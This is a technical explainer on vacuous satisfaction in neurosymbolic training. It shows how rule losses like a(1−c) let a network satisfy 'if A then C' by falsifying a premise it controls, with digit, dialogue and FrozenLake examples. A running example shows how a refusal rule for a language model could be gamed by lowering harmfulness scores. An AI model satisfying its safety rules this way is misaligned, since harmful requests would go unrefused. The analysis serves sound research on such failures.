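# Vacuous satisfaction of learned rules when the network controls the premise

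## How an if-then rule becomes a training loss

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters. In ordinary supervised training, people supply examples labelled with the right answers, and a loss function turns the network's errors on them into a single number. An algorithm then changes the parameters to make that number smaller. Some knowledge fits this scheme badly because it comes as a general rule rather than as thousands of labelled examples. Neurosymbolic AI, the field that combines neural networks with formal logic, has therefore developed ways to translate rules into losses, so that a network can learn from a rule much as it learns from labels. *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints* (Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, 2024) gives two reasons for doing this: real data are often noisy or sparse, and people want a guarantee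 that the network's predictions comply with what they already know.

Most such rules have the form "if A then C", where A is the premise and C the consequent. A network can satisfy such a rule by making C true wherever A is true, or by making A false, in which case C no longer matters. Logicians say that a rule with a false premise holds vacuously, so the second way is called vacuous satisfaction. It becomes a problem in training when the premise is true of the example and the network lowers its loss by no longer predicting it.

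Two rules illustrate the problem. The first is for classifying handwritten digits. In *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) removed the labels from every training image of a 6 and replaced them with a rule: if the image turned upside down is a 9, the image is a 6. The 9s kept their labels, so the classifier could learn what a 9 looks like and was supposed to use the rule to identify 6s. Takemura and Inoue (2026) used a version of the same task in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*. The second rule is for a language model that answers requests from the public: if the request is harmful, refuse.

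### When a conditional is true

Formal logic reads "if A then C" as the material implication, whose truth depends only on whether A is true and whether C is true. That leaves four cases:

| A: the turned image is a 9 | C: the image is a 6 | If A then C |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

Only the second row breaks the rule, so the rule is equivalent to "not A, or C" and to "not both A and not-C".

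The last two rows tend to surprise people, but an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* makes them easier to accept. Someone says of a figure nobody has seen, "If it's a square, it has four sides." The remark is true whether the figure turns out to be a square, a rectangle (premise false, consequent true) or a triangle (both false). So a conditional with a false premise can be true. If a conditional's truth depends only on the truth of its two parts, then every conditional with a false premise must be true.

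Philosophers have long disputed whether the everyday word "if" works this way. On the material reading, "if you touch that wire, you will get an electric shock" is true whenever nobody touches the wire, even if the wire is dead. Many philosophers find this unacceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises a related objection: on this reading, every conditional with an unlikely premise is itself likely to be true. A person who expects the Republicans to lose an election would have to agree that, if they win, they will probably double income tax. This is a problem for a theory of belief, and it also matters in a training loss, because an optimiser can make a rule likely to be true simply by making its premise unlikely.

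### Degrees of truth

An optimiser cannot use strictly true-or-false values to improve a network, because small changes in the parameters leave those values unchanged. Fuzzy logic instead lets truth take any value from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) describes a general scheme in which a neural network takes an object and returns one of these values for each predicate, such as "is a chair".

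A digit classifier outputs ten probabilities that add up to 1, one for each digit, and these can serve as degrees of truth. For the upside-down rule, the premise's degree of truth, *a*, is the probability the classifier assigns to "9" when given the turned image. The consequent's degree of truth, *c*, is the probability the same network assigns to "6" when given the original image. For the refusal rule, *a* could be a harmfulness score from a classifier and *c* the probability that the language model refuses.

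When a premise or consequent has several parts, their degrees of truth are combined so that the rule still has one *a* and one *c*. In an example from van Krieken and colleagues, if one object is a chair and another is part of it, the second object is a cushion or an armrest. Suppose the network gives 0.9 to "chair", 0.95 to "part of", 0.5 to "cushion" and 0.1 to "armrest". A common choice for "and" is to multiply the degrees of truth, which makes the premise 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. The matching formula for "or" adds the two values and subtracts their product, which makes the consequent 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.55.

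### The penalty

The truth table forbids a single combination, A true and C false. With multiplication for "and", and 1 − *c* as the degree of truth of "not C", the degree to which the network is in the forbidden row is

rule loss = *a*(1 − *c*).

If we write *u* for the consequent's shortfall, 1 − *c*, the loss becomes *a·u*. It is 0 when the premise is completely false or the consequent completely true, and it reaches its maximum of 1 only when the premise is completely true and the consequent completely false. If *a* and *c* were the probabilities of two independent events, *a*(1 − *c*) would be the probability that the rule is broken. In the furniture example, the loss is 0.855 × 0.45, or about 0.38.

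Subtracting the loss from 1 gives the rule's degree of truth, 1 − *a* + *ac*, which is known in fuzzy logic as the Reichenbach implication. Van Krieken and colleagues train their networks to maximise the weighted truth of a set of rules. For one rule under the Reichenbach formula, this is equivalent to minimising *a*(1 − *c*).

DL2, an established system for training networks with logical constraints, also uses products, although it isn't a fuzzy logic. It assigns each statement a penalty that is 0 when the statement is completely true and grows without limit as the statement gets further from being true. To get the penalty for an "or" statement, it multiplies the penalties of the parts. Since "if A then C" means "not A, or C", DL2 multiplies the penalty for "not A" by the penalty for C, so the rule's penalty is again 0 whenever either factor is 0.

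The rule loss seldom stands alone. In the usual arrangement, which Flinkow and colleagues write out, the total loss is a weighted sum:

total loss = λ₁ × prediction loss + λ₂ × rule loss.

The prediction loss measures errors against labels. The rule loss in the digit example needs no labels, which is much of its appeal. Van Krieken and colleagues labelled only 1% of their digit images and applied their rules to the other 99%. Li and colleagues point out that the method depends heavily on choosing the weights λ₁ and λ₂ well and can suffer when the two objectives compete. Flinkow and colleagues found that their own earlier comparison of logics was unfair because it relied on a setting that was hard to tune, and they switched to a procedure that adjusts the balance during training.

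### What gradient descent does with it

Gradient descent is the standard way of lowering a loss. At each step it computes the gradient, which records for every parameter how fast the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. It then moves every parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. For the rule loss the relevant rates are

∂(rule loss)/∂*a* = 1 − *c*  and  ∂(rule loss)/∂*c* = −*a*.

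The first is positive whenever the consequent falls short, so descent lowers *a*. The second is negative whenever the premise has any truth, so descent raises *c*. These are the premise update and the consequent update. By the chain rule of calculus, the gradient for a single parameter θ adds the two together:

∂(rule loss)/∂θ = (1 − *c*) · ∂*a*/∂θ − *a* · ∂*c*/∂θ.

For an unlabelled 6 with *a* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.3, the rule loss is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If descent could adjust *a* and *c* directly, a step size of 0.1 would lower *a* by 0.07 to 0.73 and raise *c* by 0.08 to 0.38, reducing the loss to about 0.45. Part of that improvement comes from raising *c*, as the rule's author wanted, and the rest comes from the network becoming less sure that an upside-down 6 looks like a 9. Actual training changes the parameters θ, so how far *a* and *c* move also depends on how sensitive each is to θ.

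Flinkow and colleagues explain that the two updates correspond to modus ponens and modus tollens, both valid inferences. In modus ponens, C follows from "if A then C" and A. The consequent update matches this pattern, since it raises *c* more strongly when the premise is truer. In modus tollens, not-A follows from "if A then C" and not-C, which is the pattern of the premise update. If a network reports a white raven despite the rule that all ravens are black, it may have mistaken the colour or the bird, and the formula *a*(1 − *c*) has the same value in either case.

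Other formulas divide the correction differently. The fuzzy implications below all agree with the truth table when *a* and *c* are exactly 0 or 1, but they disagree in between, where training takes place. For each implication, the table below gives the rule's degree of truth *I* and its partial derivatives, except at the points where the formula switches between cases.

| Implication | Truth of the rule, *I* | ∂*I*/∂*a* | ∂*I*/∂*c* |
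|---|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach | 1 − *a* + *ac* | −(1 − *c*) | *a* |
| Łukasiewicz | min(1, 1 − *a* + *c*) | −1 if *a* > *c*, else 0 | 1 if *a* > *c*, else 0 |
| Kleene-Dienes | max(1 − *a*, *c*) | −1 if *a* + *c* < 1, else 0 | 1 if *a* + *c* > 1, else 0 |
| Gödel | 1 if *a* ≤ *c*, else *c* | 0 | 1 if *a* > *c*, else 0 |

The loss is 1 − *I*, so a negative entry under ∂*I*/∂*a* means that descent lowers the premise's value, *a*. At *a* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.3, descent with the Łukasiewicz formula lowers the premise and raises the consequent at the same rate. With Kleene-Dienes, it changes only the consequent at that point, but if *c* drops to 0.1, it changes only the premise. Van Krieken and colleagues call this choice between premise and consequent somewhat arbitrary.

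Van Krieken and colleagues consider the Gödel formula a poor implication to train with, even though it never lowers the premise and so might seem to prevent vacuous satisfaction. At *a* = 0.1 and *c* = 0, for instance, it raises the consequent at full strength although the network gives both parts of the rule low truth values. The Reichenbach formula would raise the consequent with a strength of only 0.1. Of the four formulas, Flinkow and colleagues credit only Reichenbach with following both modus ponens and modus tollens closely. Its derivatives also change smoothly with *a* and *c*, which makes it the natural standard.

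In one variation, van Krieken and colleagues multiply the rule's truth values across examples and take the negative logarithm, so each example contributes −log(1 − *a*(1 − *c*)) to the loss. This divides both derivatives by the rule's truth value for that example. Examples that badly violate the rule therefore get stronger corrections, but the ratio between the premise and consequent updates stays the same. For the 6 above, which has a truth value of 0.44, both updates grow by a factor of about 2.3.

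### Trunk, head and stop-gradient

A network with several outputs usually shares most of its layers among them. These shared layers, called the trunk, turn the raw input into a list of numbers. A head is a small output layer that computes one of the outputs from this list. In the digit network of van Krieken and colleagues, convolutional and fully connected layers reduce each image to 50 numbers. One head classifies the digit from these numbers, and another compares the numbers for two images to predict whether they show the same digit. A change to the trunk can alter the output of every head.

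The stop-gradient operation lets a programmer use a value in a calculation without letting training adjust it through that calculation. In *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017) define it as the identity when the network computes its output, with partial derivatives of zero, so that its operand behaves as a constant. The common software libraries all provide it, for example as `stop_gradient` in JAX and `torch.Tensor.detach` in PyTorch. The PyTorch method returns a new tensor (an array of numbers) that shares its stored values with the original but is cut off from the record the library uses to compute gradients, so programmers speak of "detaching" a value.

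For the refusal rule, imagine a simplified model with one head that scores harmfulness and another that gives the probability of refusing:

```
h = trunk(request)
a = harm_head(h)
c = refusal_head(h)
rule_loss = stop_gradient(a) * (1 - c)
```

With *a* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.3, the rule loss is 0.56, the same as without the stop-gradient. The derivative with respect to *c* is still −0.8, but the derivative with respect to *a* drops from 0.7 to 0, so the rule loss does not update the harmfulness head. It still updates the trunk through *c*.

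## Fixed premises and premises the network predicts

With the stop-gradient in place, the harmfulness score *a* in the refusal example is between a label and an ordinary prediction. Training still updates the harmfulness head and the trunk beneath it, so the model may later score the same request differently, whereas an annotator's label would stay the same. Two tests distinguish such cases by what effect training can have on the premise's value for a fixed example.

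### Two tests for a premise

The *gradient test* checks whether a gradient of the rule loss reaches the premise. A premise passes if the training software computes a nonzero ∂*a*/∂θ for at least one trained parameter. The premise update depends on this derivative. Altszyler, Brusco and colleagues (2020) make the same point in *Zero-shot Multi-Domain Dialog State Tracking Using Descriptive Rules*, where they explain that training updates every parameter reachable from the loss and that an operation without a usable derivative breaks the path.

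A premise passes the *dependence test* if some update of the trained parameters could change its value. If *a*(x, θ) is the premise's value on example x under parameters θ, this means that *a*(x, θ) and *a*(x, θ′) differ for some pair of settings that training could reach. The update can come from any loss, including the prediction loss, another rule's loss, or this rule's own loss when it updates the consequent through a trunk shared with the premise.

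A fixed premise fails both tests. A model-controlled premise passes the dependence test and may also pass the gradient test. A live prediction, which is the network's current output fed straight into the loss, passes both, while a detached prediction passes only the dependence test. No premise can pass only the gradient test, because a value that no parameter affects gives the parameters no gradient.

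Altszyler and colleagues used both kinds of rules to train a dialogue state tracker, a program that records what a user wants during a conversation, such as an expensive hotel or a cheap restaurant. They deleted every price-range label from the training dialogues and wrote twelve rules to teach price ranges instead, using the same rule loss, *a*(1 − *c*). Six rules had premises about the user's words. For example, if the user says something like "expensive" and something like "hotel", the tracker should predict an expensive hotel. The other six carried forward the tracker's previous prediction. If that prediction was an expensive hotel and the user has not said anything like "moderate" or "cheap", the next prediction should be an expensive hotel too.

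The tracker did learn price ranges from the rules. Its average F1 score on price ranges (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) was 0.49 when the rules had a weight of 30, but only 0.09 when they had a weight of 10. Each average comes from three runs. The experiment doesn't show how much each set of rules contributed.

The premise of a carry-forward rule can be fixed on one example and model-controlled on another, because it combines the network's previous prediction with a match on the user's words. Let *p* be the previous prediction's probability and *m* the degree to which the user avoided words like "moderate" and "cheap". The premise then has truth value *a* = *p·m*, and if the word match is fixed, ∂*a*/∂θ = *m* · ∂*p*/∂θ. When the user has just said "cheap", *m* is 0 and the premise is false whatever the network predicts. On any other turn, the network can change the premise's truth value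 through *p*.

For rules like these, Altszyler and colleagues suggest freezing the premise, either by stopping the gradient in the program or by replacing the probability with the tracker's single top choice. A tiny change in the parameters doesn't change the top choice, so no gradient gets through, but enough tiny changes will eventually change it. With either method, the premise fails the gradient test but passes the dependence test.

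### Eight cases

| Where the premise's value comes from | Does a gradient of the rule loss reach it? | Can any update change it? | Kind of premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| An annotator's label | No | No | Fixed |
| A keyword match on the input | No | No | Fixed |
| The same match with trainable word embeddings | Yes for a graded score, no for a hard threshold | Yes | Model-controlled |
| A frozen classifier that reads the raw input | No | No | Fixed |
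| A pseudo-label from an earlier version of the model | No | Only when someone recomputes the labels | Fixed within a round |
| A live prediction | Yes | Yes | Model-controlled |
| A live prediction, detached | No | Yes | Model-controlled |
| A verdict the model writes before it is rewarded | Not through the text, but through the verdict's probability | Yes | Model-controlled |

An annotator's label fixes a premise only if the rule loss uses that label. In *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, He, Dai and Li (2022) built a small artificial dataset in which each of four colours goes with one of four shapes. The training set labelled the shapes but not the colours. One of their rules was "if it is a circle, it is blue", so every example had a label for the premise. But the rule loss used the network's predicted shape instead, so the network controlled the premise.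 In one run the network ended up misclassifying shapes it had labels for, which He and colleagues attribute to the rule loss favouring a false premise and outweighing the labels.

A single loss can also mix known facts with predictions. *Injecting Logical Constraints into Neural Networks via Straight-Through Estimators* (2023) takes a statement's truth value from the data if they provide one, and otherwise from the network's rounded prediction. Suppose the network gives three statements probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.9, and the data list the first as a fact. The first statement's truth value is 1 despite the network's 0.3, and training cannot change it. The other two probabilities are rounded at one half, to 0 and 1. Rules whose premises consist entirely of known facts get a separate loss term.

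Rounding normally blocks the gradient, as taking the top choice does. A straight-through estimator avoids this by rounding in the forward computation and ignoring the rounding when it computes gradients. A rounded prediction can therefore pass the gradient test even though its exact derivative is zero almost everywhere, which is why the test refers to the gradient the software computes.

A small change in the program can turn a keyword match from a fixed premise into one the network predicts. Altszyler and colleagues match words by their embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar meanings, and check whether any word in the user's sentence is close enough to, say, "cheap". If the embeddings stay fixed during training, so does the result for a given sentence. If they are trainable, training can move "pricey" away from "expensive" until the two no longer match. The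 rule loss can push them apart directly if the match uses a graded similarity score, but only other losses can do so if it uses a hard threshold.

A frozen classifier gives a fixed premise if it takes the raw request as input. If it takes the output of a trunk that is still being trained, its weights stay fixed but its inputs change. The gradient also flows through the frozen layers into the trunk, so the premise passes both tests.

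Pseudo-labels are a model's own predictions, saved and then treated as labels. Within one round of training they stay fixed, as an annotator's labels do. If the developers recompute them between rounds, changes to the model's predictions in the first round carry over into the premises of the second. Whether such a premise counts as fixed therefore depends on whether one considers a single round or several.

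A written verdict differs from the other cases because gradients can't pass through a sampled word. Reinforcement learning instead makes outputs, including the verdict, more likely when they receive more reward.

### When the model influences which examples it meets

A reinforcement learning agent learns by acting and receiving rewards, so its behaviour determines which situations it trains on. It may be unable to change whether the premise is true in a given situation but still have a large effect on how often that situation comes up. An analysis that holds the example constant misses this effect.

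Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, illustrates this with FrozenLake, a small grid on which an agent must reach a goal without stepping into a hole. Some squares are labeled *act* or *reset*, and the rule is that if the agent visits *act*, it must visit *reset* later. Bacchiani compares two eight-move routes to the goal. One goes through *act* and then *reset*. The other never touches *act*, so it satisfies the rule vacuously. Both routes earn the same reward and satisfy the full specification.

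Once the agent has taken a route, no update can change whether the route included *act*. By both tests the premise is fixed. Yet training can still produce an agent for which the premise is almost never true. The reason is easiest to see in the expected rule loss, where p(x) is the probability that example x comes up:

expected rule loss = Σ p(x) · *a*(x) · *u*(x).

Here *a*(x) is fixed, but p and *u* both depend on the trained parameters. By the product rule, the gradient is

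Σ (∂p/∂θ) · *a* · *u* + Σ p · *a* · (∂*u*/∂θ).

The second sum is the usual consequent update. The first makes examples that break the rule less likely. Suppose the premise is true in half of all episodes and the consequent falls short by 0.6 in each of those, so the expected loss is 0.3. If the agent learns to trigger the premise in only one episode out of ten, the loss drops to 0.06, although the agent is no better at satisfying the consequent.

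This is avoidance rather than premise falsification, since the premise really is false of the routes the agent now takes. Whether it is a fault depends on the rule's purpose. An agent that lights no fires does nothing wrong under the rule "if you light a fire, put it out", but it falls short if the designers wanted an agent that knows how to put fires out.

Something similar can happen without reinforcement learning. Suppose the developers of the refusal model select the new training requests that its harmfulness classifier is least sure about, then have people label them. The labels are fixed, but if the classifier becomes confidently wrong about one sort of harmful request, few requests of that sort will reach the annotators. This is a side effect of training, because the rule loss doesn't normally send a gradient through the selection step. In FrozenLake, training is meant to change which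 routes the agent takes. We can apply the two tests to p(x) as well as to *a*. The refusal model's selection step passes only the dependence test, while an agent whose reward includes the rule passes both.

Even in FrozenLake, a vacuous route doesn't prove that the rule caused the agent to take it. Bacchiani first tests for vacuity by supposing that *reset* were impossible, so that the rule would amount to "never visit *act*". A successful route that still satisfies the specification didn't need *reset*. Bacchiani then calculates the lowest probability of such a route among all policies (ways of behaving) that satisfy the specification with a given probability. If even the lowest probability is high, the environment has forced the vacuity. In the example it hasn't, because the route through *act* and *reset* is just as good.

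Bacchiani proves that weakening the rule, retraining, and checking whether the behaviour changes can mislead us about why the agent settled on the other route. The original and weakened objectives may share perfect solutions, so any difference between the two trained agents might come from which of these each run happened to reach. Similarly, a low *a* at the end of training isn't enough to establish premise falsification, which requires *a* to fall *because* lowering it reduces the rule loss.

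### When no example makes the premise true

A rule can also be vacuous before training starts. Suppose annotators label every request in the refusal model's training set, and the set contains only recipes and homework questions. Then *a* is 0 everywhere, and so are the rule loss and the consequent update, whose strength is *a*. A satisfaction report would show 100%, but the model would have learned nothing about refusing. The optimiser did not cause this problem, and to fix it the developers need to add harmful requests to the training set.

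When the network predicts the premise, it will rarely give a harmless request a score of exactly 0, so the rule still produces a loss. For a homework question with premise *a* = 0.05 and consequent *c* = 0, the rule loss is only 0.05, but its derivative is 1 with respect to *a* and −0.05 with respect to *c*. Training therefore pushes the premise down twenty times as hard as it pushes the consequent up. Lowering the harmfulness score is correct for this question, but the same parameters also produce the scores for harmful requests. After thousands of these small corrections, the model may give every request a low score.

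He and colleagues saw this happen in their dataset of colours and shapes. They point out that in many datasets a large share of the examples never meet a given rule's premise but still contribute to the gradient. In their dataset, most points were neither blue nor circular. The network predicted the colours correctly at first, but after training with a single rule it no longer predicted blue. This counts as premise falsification because some points were blue, even though He and colleagues attribute most of the pressure to points that weren't. If no premise in the training set were true, there would be nothing to falsify, and the harm would appear only when someone later sent the model a harmful request.

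The toy experiment uses a network with a single hidden layer and only one rule, although the data would have supported several. He and colleagues expect the problem to be avoidable when the rules are complete enough to expose the error or there are enough labels to correct it. The experiment does show that examples with false premises are harmless when the premise is fixed but can cause harm when the network predicts it.

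### Wrong labels

If an annotator marks a harmful request as harmless, the result resembles premise falsification. The premise is true but its recorded value is 0, so the rule is satisfied whatever the value of the consequent. However, the annotator's mistake predates training and stays the same with more epochs or a different random seed. In premise falsification, the network gives the premise a high value at some point and a lower one later.

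Annotators also make mistakes in both directions, whereas premise falsification only lowers *a*. If they mark a harmless request as harmful, then *a* = 1 and the rule loss teaches the model to refuse a request it should answer. A keyword match makes similar mistakes, such as missing a user who wants a hotel that "won't break the bank".

One problem can cause the other when developers recompute pseudo-labels between rounds. If training in one round leads the network to predict wrongly that a premise is false, the next round uses that prediction as a fixed label. Nobody could tell from the second round alone that an optimiser had produced the wrong label.

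### Right answers from the wrong concepts

Reasoning shortcuts are harder to distinguish from premise falsification, partly because some authors use the same name for both. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) defines a reasoning shortcut as a case where a system predicts labels accurately and in line with the rules, but does so by attaching the wrong meanings to its concepts.

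Marconato and colleagues' main example is a self-driving car that must stop exactly when there is a pedestrian or a red light. The training data consist of dashcam images labelled with the correct action, stop or go, but not with pedestrians or red lights. A network that mixes up the two concepts still gets every action right, so the training loss does not penalize the confusion. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) therefore treats reasoning shortcuts as unintended optima. The confusion matters once the rules change. Marconato and colleagues imagine putting the same network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. Since the network reports pedestrians as red lights, the ambulance would drive on with people in the road.

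The network predicts the premise in this example, "there is a pedestrian or a red light", but the rule loss does not lower that prediction on an image where the car should stop. The label already makes the consequent true, so *c* = 1, *u* = 0, and the premise update is zero. The other half of the rule, that the car stops *only* if there is a pedestrian or a red light, raises the prediction. The network correctly predicts that at least one of them is present but misidentifies which.

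Reasoning shortcuts can also occur when the premise is fixed. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) considers a network with four outputs that should stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The only constraints are that the first and fourth digits add up to 3 and that the second and third do too. Eight one-to-one assignments satisfy both constraints, and seven of them are wrong, including the one that swaps 1 and 2. If the data supply the sums, each constraint can be read as the rule "if the label is 3, these two digits add up to 3", whose premise is fixed. The network cannot satisfy this rule by making the premise false, but all seven shortcuts remain.

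Takemura and Inoue call the two problems constraint satisfaction shortcuts and cognition shortcuts. They test the first with the upside-down 6s. For the second, they use handwritten sums with digits from 0 to 4, restricted to 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. A network that reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3 gets all four sums right, because 3 + 2 is 5 and 3 + 3 is 6. So does a network that reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1 and 4 as 2.

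A broad enough definition would cover both problems. Takemura and colleagues count any unintended assignment of concepts that satisfies the constraints as a reasoning shortcut, which on its face could include a network that never predicts blue. But most of their analysis considers only assignments that use every concept exactly once, which excludes such a network because it leaves blue unused.

Marconato and colleagues stress that reasoning shortcuts can arise even with noiseless labels, correct rules and training data that cover every combination of concepts. They also warn that nobody can detect a shortcut from label predictions alone, since a network that confuses pedestrians with red lights can be as accurate as one that doesn't. Premise falsification is easier to detect in the digit task because a network that has learned to reject the premise still cannot recognise a 6.

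## Why control of the premise lets training falsify it

The rule loss *a·u* measures how close a network is to the forbidden row of the truth table, and it falls however the network moves away from that row. Whether training can move it away by making the premise false depends on what the trained parameters can change. The argument runs as follows:

1. On a single example, the rule loss is zero exactly when *a* = 0 or *u* = 0.
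2. If the premise is fixed and true, *a* stays at 1 and the loss equals *u*, so training can remove the loss only by making the consequent true.
3. If the network predicts the premise, training may also be able to remove the loss by lowering *a* to 0, whatever the value of *u*.
4. Whenever the consequent falls short, the premise update lowers *a*. The strength of this update, 1 − *c*, doesn't depend on whether the premise is true of the example.
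5. Training can therefore lower the loss by making the network reject a true premise.

Training can falsify the premise, but how far it does so depends on the starting values of *a* and *c*, how the network computes them, and the other terms in the loss.

### Two ways to reach zero

The rule loss over a training set is the sum of *a·u* over its examples. No term can be negative, so the sum is zero only if every term is zero. When annotators' labels supply the premises, each *a* is 0 or 1, and the sum is the total shortfall on the examples labelled 1. It is zero only if *c* = 1 on all of them, which is what the rule's author wanted.

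When the network predicts the premises, *a* = 0 everywhere is also a minimum, and training may reach it much more easily. A head normally adds a constant, called a bias, to its score for every input, so lowering the bias lowers *a* on all examples at once, whereas the digit classifier has to learn what a 6 looks like to make *c* = 1 on the right images.

Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2019) state in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Differentiable Reasoning* that the loss is at its global minimum when the premise is false and the consequent is true for every object. Under the rule that all ravens are black, a network at this minimum would classify nothing as a raven and everything as black. Doing both minimises the loss, but doing either one would be enough.

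A later paper, *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024), describes the full set of minima using the example of a traffic light whose red and green lamps cannot both be on. If a network gives the lamps separate probabilities, the loss depends on their product, just as the rule loss depends on *a·u*. Its minima form two lines, one where red has probability 0 and one where green does. For an if-then rule, the corresponding lines are *a* = 0, with any value of *c*, and *c* = 1, with any value of *a*.

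An implicant of a constraint is a partial assignment of truth values that guarantees the constraint whatever the remaining values are. Their general theorem states that a network that treats its statements as independent minimises the loss if and only if the truth values to which it gives probability 1 form an implicant. "Not A" and "C" are each implicants of "if A then C", so such a network must give probability 1 to at least one of them to minimise the loss.

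The product loss also pushes the network towards certainty, which the rule does not require. Suppose an image is equally likely to be a 6 or a 0, so that the turned image is equally likely to be a 9 or a 0. The premise and the consequent are then either both true or both false, and the rule holds either way. Yet a network that reports *a* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, because the product treats the two as independent. Gradient descent reduces this loss by making the network more certain, even though the network has no evidence about which digit the image shows. A network that gave a joint probability to each row of the truth table could assign 0 to the row where the premise is true and the consequent is false, and stay undecided about the others.

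### Which minimum gradient descent reaches

The simplest version of the problem lets descent adjust *a* and *u* directly, in very small steps. The derivative of *a·u* is *u* with respect to *a*, and *a* with respect to *u*, so

d*a*/d*t* = −*u*  and  d*u*/d*t* = −*a*.

Each quantity decreases at a rate equal to the other's value. By the chain rule, *a*² and *u*² both change at the rate −2*au*, so *a*² − *u*² stays constant throughout training.

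Nguyen and Montúfar (2026) study such constants in neural networks in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*. They use the general test that a function of the parameters stays constant if its gradient is always perpendicular to the gradient of the loss. Here the two gradients are (2*a*, −2*u*) and (*u*, *a*), and their dot product is 2*au* − 2*au* = 0. One of their examples, a network that multiplies its input by two weight matrices in turn, also preserves differences between squared weights.

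Since *a*² − *u*² cannot change sign, whichever of *a* and *u* starts out larger is still positive when the other reaches zero. At that point the loss is zero and training stops. Two starts with the same premise value show the two outcomes:

- **From *a* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.5**, the shortfall is 0.5 and the constant is 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.11. The shortfall reaches zero first, leaving *c* = 1 and *a* = √0.11, or about 0.33.
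- **From *a* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.2**, the shortfall is 0.8 and the constant is 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28. The premise reaches zero first, leaving *u* = √0.28, or about 0.53, so *c* is about 0.47. The network satisfies the rule vacuously.

Van Krieken and colleagues describe the *c* = 0.5 case in words in their 2020 paper, warning that a network that gives "raven" 0.6 and "black" 0.5 could end up with 0.3 for "raven" and 1 for "black". The rule isn't vacuously satisfied there, since the consequent is true. But if the bird is a raven, training has still partly falsified the premise, and a classifier with a cut-off of 0.5 would no longer label it as one. Similarly, the unlabelled 6 from the first section starts with *a* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.3 and ends with *a* at about 0.39 and *c* = 1.

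The line *a* = *u*, or equivalently *a* + *c* = 1, separates the two outcomes. The 2019 paper by van Krieken and colleagues gives the same condition for a single step, in which the consequent gets the larger update whenever *a* > 1 − *c*. The constant extends this condition to the whole of training. A run reaches the point they name as the global minimum, where the premise is false and the consequent is true, only if it starts exactly on the line.

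The logarithmic version of the loss changes only the speed of training, so it leads to the same end points. The same is true of any smooth loss that always rises with *a·u*.

Real training takes finite steps, which change the constant. *The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) shows this in a model with two multiplied factors, where finite steps shrink the imbalance between the factors that very small steps would preserve. For the rule loss, a step of size η multiplies *a*² − *u*² by 1 − η². With η = 0.1, the start at *c* = 0.5 reaches *c* = 1 after twelve steps with *a* at 0.31, instead of the 0.33 that very small steps would give. The start at *c* = 0.2 reaches *a* = 0 after ten steps with *c* at 0.50 instead of 0.47. The constant shrinks without changing sign, so each start still ends on the same side.

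The other fuzzy implications send the same two starts to different places:

| Implication | From *a* = 0.6, *c* = 0.5 | From *a* = 0.6, *c* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach | *a* = 0.33, *c* = 1 | *a* = 0, *c* = 0.47 |
| Łukasiewicz | *a* = 0.55, *c* = 0.55 | *a* = 0.40, *c* = 0.40 |
| Kleene-Dienes | *a* = 0.6, *c* = 1 | *a* = 0, *c* = 0.2 |
| Gödel | *a* = 0.6, *c* = 0.6 | *a* = 0.6, *c* = 0.6 |

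All eight end points have zero loss under their own formula. The Kleene-Dienes loss is the smaller of *a* and *u*, and descent lowers only that one. The dividing line is the same as for Reichenbach, but the results are more extreme, because the premise either keeps its starting value or falls to zero. Li and colleagues list sensitivity to the starting point among the weaknesses of logics built on maximum and minimum, and give it as one reason for the adjustable weights in their own method. Under Łukasiewicz, the truth values of the premise and conclusion meet in the middle, and the rule counts as completely true although the network is sure of neither.

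### Sigmoid outputs

A head that answers a yes-or-no question usually computes a score of any size and passes it through the sigmoid function, which turns it into a value *a* between 0 and 1. When training changes the score slightly, *a* changes by *a*(1 − *a*) times as much, so it changes little when it is already close to 0 or 1.

This factor enters twice. The chain rule applies it when the gradient passes from *a* back to the score, and it applies again when the new score changes *a*. If separate scores produce the premise and the consequent, then

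d*a*/d*t* = −*u* · *a*²(1 − *a*)²  and  d*u*/d*t* = −*a* · *u*²(1 − *u*)².

The ratio of the premise's speed to the consequent's is *a*(1 − *a*)² to *u*(1 − *u*)². The table compares this with the ratio under direct adjustment, which is *u* to *a*. A figure above 1 means the premise falls faster than the consequent rises.

| *a* | *c* | Direct adjustment | Sigmoid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
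| 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.02 | 1.6 | 245 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.25 |

In the third row, the network is confidently wrong about the consequent. Because 1 − *u* equals *c*, the consequent's speed contains the factor *c*², which is 0.0004 here, so the consequent barely moves and the premise takes almost the whole correction. In the last row, the network is even more confident in the premise, so the consequent moves four times as fast, though both now move slowly. A true premise is therefore most at risk when the network is only moderately confident in it and gives the consequent a value near zero.

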